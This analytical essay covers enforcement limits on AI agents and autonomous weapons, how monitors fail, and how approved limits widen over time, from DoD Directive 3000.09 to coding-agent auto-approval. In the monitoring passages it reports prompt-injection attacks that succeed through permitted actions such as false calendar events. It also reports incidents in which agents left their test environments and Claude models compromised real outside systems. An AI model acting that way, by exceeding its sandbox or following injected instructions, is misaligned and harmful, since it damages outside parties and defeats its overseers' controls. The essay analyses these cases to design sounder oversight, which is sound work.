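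This works because a few measurable quantities determine how close the aircraft is to disaster, and because engineers can check the recovery. An agent's running total of refunds can be measured like altitude, and stopping further refunds is a simple and safe recovery. Most of what an agent does has no such measure. For example, nobody knows how to measure how close a draft email is to revealing a secret, and the email can't be retrieved once it is sent.

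Stopping an agent is usually safer than having a naval gun hold its fire, but it can still leave things in a bad state. If the agent stops after cancelling one hotel and before booking another, the traveller has nowhere to sleep. Designers can make stopping safer by leaving a way to recover, for example by holding outgoing mail for ten minutes, moving deleted files to a bin, or saving database changes only when the whole set is complete.

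*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May 2026, combines a check of this kind with two earlier ones. In its example, a carer asks a robot to visit residents in rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone who is resting. The user layer checks the plan before the robot looks at its surroundings. It would reject a plan that left out the water or took the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer then checks whether the robot may act in its surroundings, and sets how much it may do there without a further check. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer monitors the robot's movements continuously, limits the force of its arm, and stops the robot if a resident steps into its path.

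The paper argues that no single check could do all of this, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A check on the plan can't know that somebody will step into the corridor. Safety requires all three layers to work, so the layers aren't backups for one another. If each works with probability 0.99, the chance that all three do is at least

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97

This holds even if their failures are related. At 0.95 each, the guarantee falls to 0.85.

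These probabilities are hard to obtain for a language model. Each step in an agent's work depends on the earlier ones, so testers can't treat the steps as independent trials. They also have to estimate the probabilities again whenever the developer changes the model. If the layers share a model, one weakness may defeat several of them. The paper lists these as open problems and does not test the design on a real agent. The functional layer closely resembles run-time assurance. The user layer must judge whether a plan matches what a person meant, which no short program can do, so it is likely to remain a limit on behaviour.

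### What enforcement does not reach

An agent can have effects through people, and these never pass through an enforcement point. Suppose an agent has no access to payments but may write to the accounts department. It wrongly reports that a supplier has changed banks, either by mistake or because of a forged letter, and a clerk sends the next payment to the wrong account. The agent only sent a message it was allowed to send. Shi and colleagues say Progent does not cover attacks that affect only an agent's text. The company can add a check on the human side, such as having clerks phone a supplier before changing its bank details. Many companies already do this because human fraudsters send similar letters.

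A monitor also can't detect when a permitted action is the wrong one. InjecAgent includes 510 attacks that do harm directly instead of stealing data, and Muruaga's rules let 60.4% of them succeed because each of those needed only one permitted action. In the AgentDojo tests, 18 attacks got through, and 12 of those created calendar events. An agent that is allowed to schedule real meetings can also schedule false ones, and the monitor records the same type of action in both cases. Stricter rules could fix the date and guests in advance, but writing them would require someone to do most of the agent's work first.

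The boundary can also have flaws. Agents left their test environments several times in 2026, and leading models are now good at breaking into networks, so a gap that was once harmless may now cause harm. McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that, after OpenAI disclosed such a case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had compromised the real systems of outside organisations.

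Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environments online. Everyone assumed the isolation was enforced when it had only been declared. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models, which it had left off for the tests, would have blocked the behaviour, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often deployed agents would do the same. They do show that a company should check its boundary before relying on it, for example by trying to reach an outside address from the test environment before each run.

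### Systems that are narrow in ability

A developer could avoid much of this by building systems that couldn't do much harm even if they escaped their limits. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists, and a hidden instruction couldn't make it delete someone's email. A limit on ability applies wherever the system operates, just as a slow robot is slow everywhere. In the formula that separates harm inside an envelope from harm outside it, enforcement makes the system less likely to act outside, and narrow ability reduces the harm if it does. A developer can use both, and a weak system is also less likely to find a gap in its boundary.

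The strongest objection is that useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. An agent that repairs security flaws has to be able to find them, and a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous can help a chemist avoid them or choose them. Developers could try to remove particular skills from a general model or leave certain subjects out of its training. But they would have to show that the skill is absent, and a model may have a skill that tests fail to draw out. Someone could also restore some of the missing abilities by connecting the model to other tools.

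Narrow systems also cost more to build. One general model can do thousands of jobs, while a separate system for each job would need its own data, training and tests. Customers will tend to choose the general model if it does the job better, so a developer who offers only narrow systems may lose them to a competitor. The extra cost matters less where one task repeats millions of times and mistakes are expensive, as in balancing a power grid, because a special system then costs little compared with the errors. Even there, a narrow system can do a lot of harm. Knight Capital's router could do almost nothing except send orders, and it lost the firm more than $460 million.

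For many jobs, a company can divide the work between a general model and a fixed program. A shop could use the model to read a customer's letter and pick out the order number and type of fault, then have a short program look up the order and decide on the refund. The model can still misread the letter, and the customer can still lie in it. But the program accepts only an order number and a fault from a fixed list, so nothing else in the letter can affect the payment, and the shop can test the program on every fault on the list.

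## How limits widen after autonomy has been granted

A shop that has tested a refund program can raise the maximum refund a month later by changing one number. The program works as well as before, but nobody has tested it on the larger claims it now handles. The fifth premise of the argument for autonomy, that the limits stay as approved, is meant to rule this out. Taken literally, it would also rule out sensible extensions, such as a robotaxi company adding a district after a year of good results next door. The argument needs only the weaker premise that people have evidence about new conditions before they widen the limits to include them.

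### The point defence exemption in 2012 and 2023

The US Department of Defense's exemption for point defence is a good test case because both versions are public. The first Directive 3000.09, from November 2012, exempted supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if they defended crewed installations or the crewed platforms that carried them. The January 2023 version broadened this exemption.

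| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a site with people | Static defence | Also networked defence, with the weapon somewhere else | Wider |
| Defending a ship or vehicle with people aboard | Weapon on board | Weapon on board or networked | Wider |
| Defending an uncrewed vehicle with lethal force | Senior review | Exempt, if operator-supervised and aimed at equipment | Wider |
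| Limits on each engagement, for all weapons | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions | Stricter |
| Substantial changes to an approved weapon | No explicit rule about a new senior review | New senior review | Stricter |
| Tests of each new operating state | Required | "Tailored", as the testing director decides | Looser |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | Can cover the legal check within the senior review | Looser |

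The last change matters less than it seems because the military services must still carry out their own legal reviews. The new rule on substantial changes is an improvement, but it does not apply to weapons that stay within the exemption, so widening the exemption also reduces the number of weapons the rule covers.

Networked defence can separate a weapon from the people it protects. A ship's crew is in the same place as its Phalanx and may know that a friendly helicopter is returning. Someone supervising a launcher 30 km away relies on a data link. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* pointed out that such a weapon might still fire after the network failed, which could save lives if an enemy had jammed the network before an attack, or kill people if the system had made a mistake. It isn't clear that this weapon would qualify for the exemption,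 which requires a design that lets operators stop the weapon even when it malfunctions. The directive does not specify how reliable the operators' link has to be.

Extending the exemption to uncrewed vehicles weakens the argument from necessity. The gun has no crew to save, but a mistaken engagement can kill as many people as before. On some missions, protecting the vehicle may save lives elsewhere, for instance if it is carrying ammunition to a unit under siege. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". In his example, a robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon to protect itself, and could fight any enemy tanks it wandered near.

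### The reasons for the change

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, described the changes to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". The Department of Defense has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and the first version was that old. The department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also cited advances in technology and changes in the department and the world.

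Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wrote that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons when jamming disrupts remotely piloted ones. He explained that systems protecting bases and ships are exempt from the senior review because they have existed for decades and the ordinary reviews are sufficient. This argument from experience is reasonable for a gun on a warship, but much weaker for an armed robot guarding an empty vehicle, because such robots have no comparable record.

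Critics disagreed about how much the revision changed. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that it was "not a policy of self-restraint" and made autonomous weapons easier to develop. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* objects that the definition of an autonomous weapon now uses "operator" instead of "human operator". The change seems minor, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

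Outsiders can't easily judge what difference the exemption makes. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. By 2023 the Pentagon would not comment on any particular weapon's review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### The revision ordered in 2026

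On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year afterwards. As of early December, no public revision could be found, so the 2023 version is still the latest available.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle like this. There is a good case for one. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. Officials could also use an annual review to tighten limits that had proved too loose. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, but it also tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so officials know the White House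 wants them to move faster.

Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former Marine, sent the Pentagon six questions about the revision on 12 June. He asked how it would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether those countries had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether an adversary might cause an accident with a hastily fielded weapon so that the host country would expel American forces. The adversary would then gain by pushing the weapon outside its tested conditions, even if the accident did no military damage. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS interviewed him about a week after he sent the letter.

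Congress could make some of the limits harder to change. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would put the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting its directive. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would provide some of the evidence that decisions about limits now lack. The draft would also give the Pentagon's testing office more work, although this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

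### How users stop approving each action

People who use software agents also widen the agents' limits, usually without a formal review. A programmer whose coding agent asks permission for every command may approve a few hundred harmless ones and then turn on automatic approval.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next. Many experienced users had evidently stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. Some of the difference may arise because people who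 stay for 750 sessions trusted the agent more from the beginning.

Part of this change follows evidence of better performance. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, and they grew smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out, so better models alone don't explain the increase. Users may have become more confident in the agent or given it longer tasks.

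A record of approvals is good evidence only if the person was paying attention. Suppose an agent makes a harmful request with probability *p*, and the user notices a harmful request with probability *d*. After *n* approvals with nothing noticed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

With 200 approvals and a user who notices every harmful request, the bound is 1.5%. If the user has begun to click without reading and would notice only one harmful request in ten, the bound is 15%. Clicking without reading makes automatic approval attractive, but it also makes the approval history less informative. A user who then lets the agent take 50 actions a day could be accepting several harmful ones daily, with no sign of them in the history.

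### Pressure to approve

Besides habit, pressure to avoid delay can lead people to widen limits without evidence. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to treat delays in handling requests for counter-drone weapons as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, required them to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

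The memo does not by itself change any weapon's autonomy, and it responds to a real danger, since drones have repeatedly flown over American bases. Delay can lead to deaths, and an official who never has to account for it may be too cautious. But the incentive seems to favor approval. Officials have to explain each refusal, but Vincent describes no matching duty to record the risk of approving a weapon too soon, so they have no approvals to explain unless something goes wrong.

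Some weapons need little engineering to become more autonomous. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets and could plausibly carry out a whole attack alone. But an operator must approve each engagement, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If that limit is mainly a matter of policy, a commander under pressure could lift it quickly. The directive would still require approval for the new use, but the weapon itself might not prevent unapproved use.

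One difference between these cases is whether anyone could have said beforehand what result would stop the change. Waymo resumed freeway trips only after installing software meant to fix a known fault. The fix later proved inadequate, but a failed test could have delayed the trips. A programmer who loosens the limits because they are tired of clicking "approve" usually hasn't set any such test.

### When a change requires a new review

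The Pentagon guards against gradual widening mainly by requiring a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the approved ones. The list is well chosen because it includes changes in a weapon's circumstances as well as in the weapon itself.

A modified weapon is compared with the version that was approved, rather than with last year's version, which matters when each change is small. Suppose officials approve a gun that engages objects flying at 150 m/s or faster, and its operators lower the minimum by 10 m/s every year. After eight years the minimum is 70 m/s, a speed that a returning helicopter can reach. A year-to-year comparison would show only a 10 m/s change, so reviewers would need the original figures to see the full drop of 80 m/s.

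The directive's weak point is that it sets no threshold for "substantially". People who want a change will tend to consider it minor. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if somebody asks. Approvals could avoid much of this problem by including numerical limits, for example that any minimum speed below 140 m/s requires a new review.

Suppose the shop's refund agent came under the same rule, and its developer replaced the underlying model every three months. The mission and the customers would stay the same, but nearly all of the algorithm would be new. If a review took four months, each model would be obsolete before anyone approved it. The shop would have to keep using old models, some of which the developer might have withdrawn, or persuade the reviewers that replacing the entire model was not a substantial change. The expected countermeasures could also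 change even if the shop did nothing, for example if fraudsters published a wording that fooled the new model.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a method better suited to frequent updates. A company ordinarily needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the company can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA assesses together with the device. The company may then make the planned changes without seeking a new authorisation for each one.

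The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, calls for a three-part plan for modifying a device. The company describes the modifications it plans to make. The company also sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including the results an update must achieve. In the third part, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, and how one might affect another. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

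For instance, a company might sell a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan could let it retrain the program on scans from new hospitals and release any version that finds at least 95% of the bleeds in scans that weren't used to train it, and does equally well on scans from each make of machine. If the company wanted the program to look for tumours as well, it would need a new authorisation.

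A plan for the refund agent could permit a new model while keeping the tools, the customers and the maximum refund the same. The new model would first recommend decisions on real requests while the current system continued to make them. At 150 requests a day, it would take 20 days to collect the 3,000 error-free cases needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. That would leave about 70 days of the model's three-month life to use it. A stricter standard might be impossible to meet. Even if the model handled every request for 90 days without an error, those 13,500 cases could not show a rate much below 1 in 4,500.

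Frequent updates also create more chances for a model to pass by luck. A model whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the test. If ten such models take it over the years, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reducing each model's chance to 1% would lower this to about 10%, but each test would need about 4,600 cases instead of 3,000.

The shop can save some work by giving the old and new models the same past letters and having staff read only those on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 2% of 10,000 letters, staff read 200. This finds errors the new model introduced, but not errors both models share. It works less well when an agent's early actions change what it encounters later, because the old records don't show what would have followed a different choice.

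Medical software is an easier case than a general-purpose agent, because its makers can usually describe the next update in advance. A new model behind an agent may have abilities that nobody planned for, such as being better at finding gaps in the agent's limits. After each update, the shop need not retest the refund cap itself, but it needs to check again that the agent cannot get around it. The plan should also require a new approval if an update adds a tool, such as one for running programs, because the shop assessed the agent without that tool.

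### What would justify a wider limit

A critic could object that all this makes limits too hard to change. Every system starts with little evidence, so its first limits are bound to be tighter than it will eventually need. If robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers, keeping them out of another city for no good reason will also lead to injuries. Operators would also have less reason to collect evidence if a good record could never widen their limits.

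This is right, so the fifth premise should not forbid all widening. But good results within the old limits support widening them only if the new conditions are similar in the ways that matter, or if someone has tested the system under them.

Suppose the shop wants to raise its agent's maximum refund from $100 to $500. The agent's record on small claims is of limited use, because larger sums attract more determined fraudsters. About 12 requests a day fall between the two limits. For a trial period, the agent could recommend a decision on each while staff decided without seeing the recommendation, so they couldn't simply approve it. If the agent recommended no wrongful refunds in the first 25 days, or 300 cases, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1%. At $500 per mistake, the expected loss would be up to $60 a day. If handling these requests costs the shop $50 a day in staff time, the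 loss could still exceed the saving. After 50 days without a mistake, the upper bound on the expected loss would fall to $30 a day, and the change would be worth making on cost alone.

The shop should keep its limit of $8,000 on each day's total refunds, so that the worst possible loss stays the same if the trial has missed something. It should also decide in advance what would make it return to the $100 limit, such as two wrongful refunds in a month. Returning should require less evidence than raising the limit, because an unnecessary return takes up only some staff time.

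The same approach would apply to the Pentagon's exemption. To justify networked defence, testers could cut and delay the data link during trials, mix friendly aircraft with the targets, and compare how often remote supervisors and on-site crews stop a wrong engagement. To justify armed escorts for uncrewed vehicles, they would also need to know who else is likely to be near the vehicles' routes. The Pentagon may have done some of this, but it doesn't mention any such results in its public explanations for the 2023 changes.
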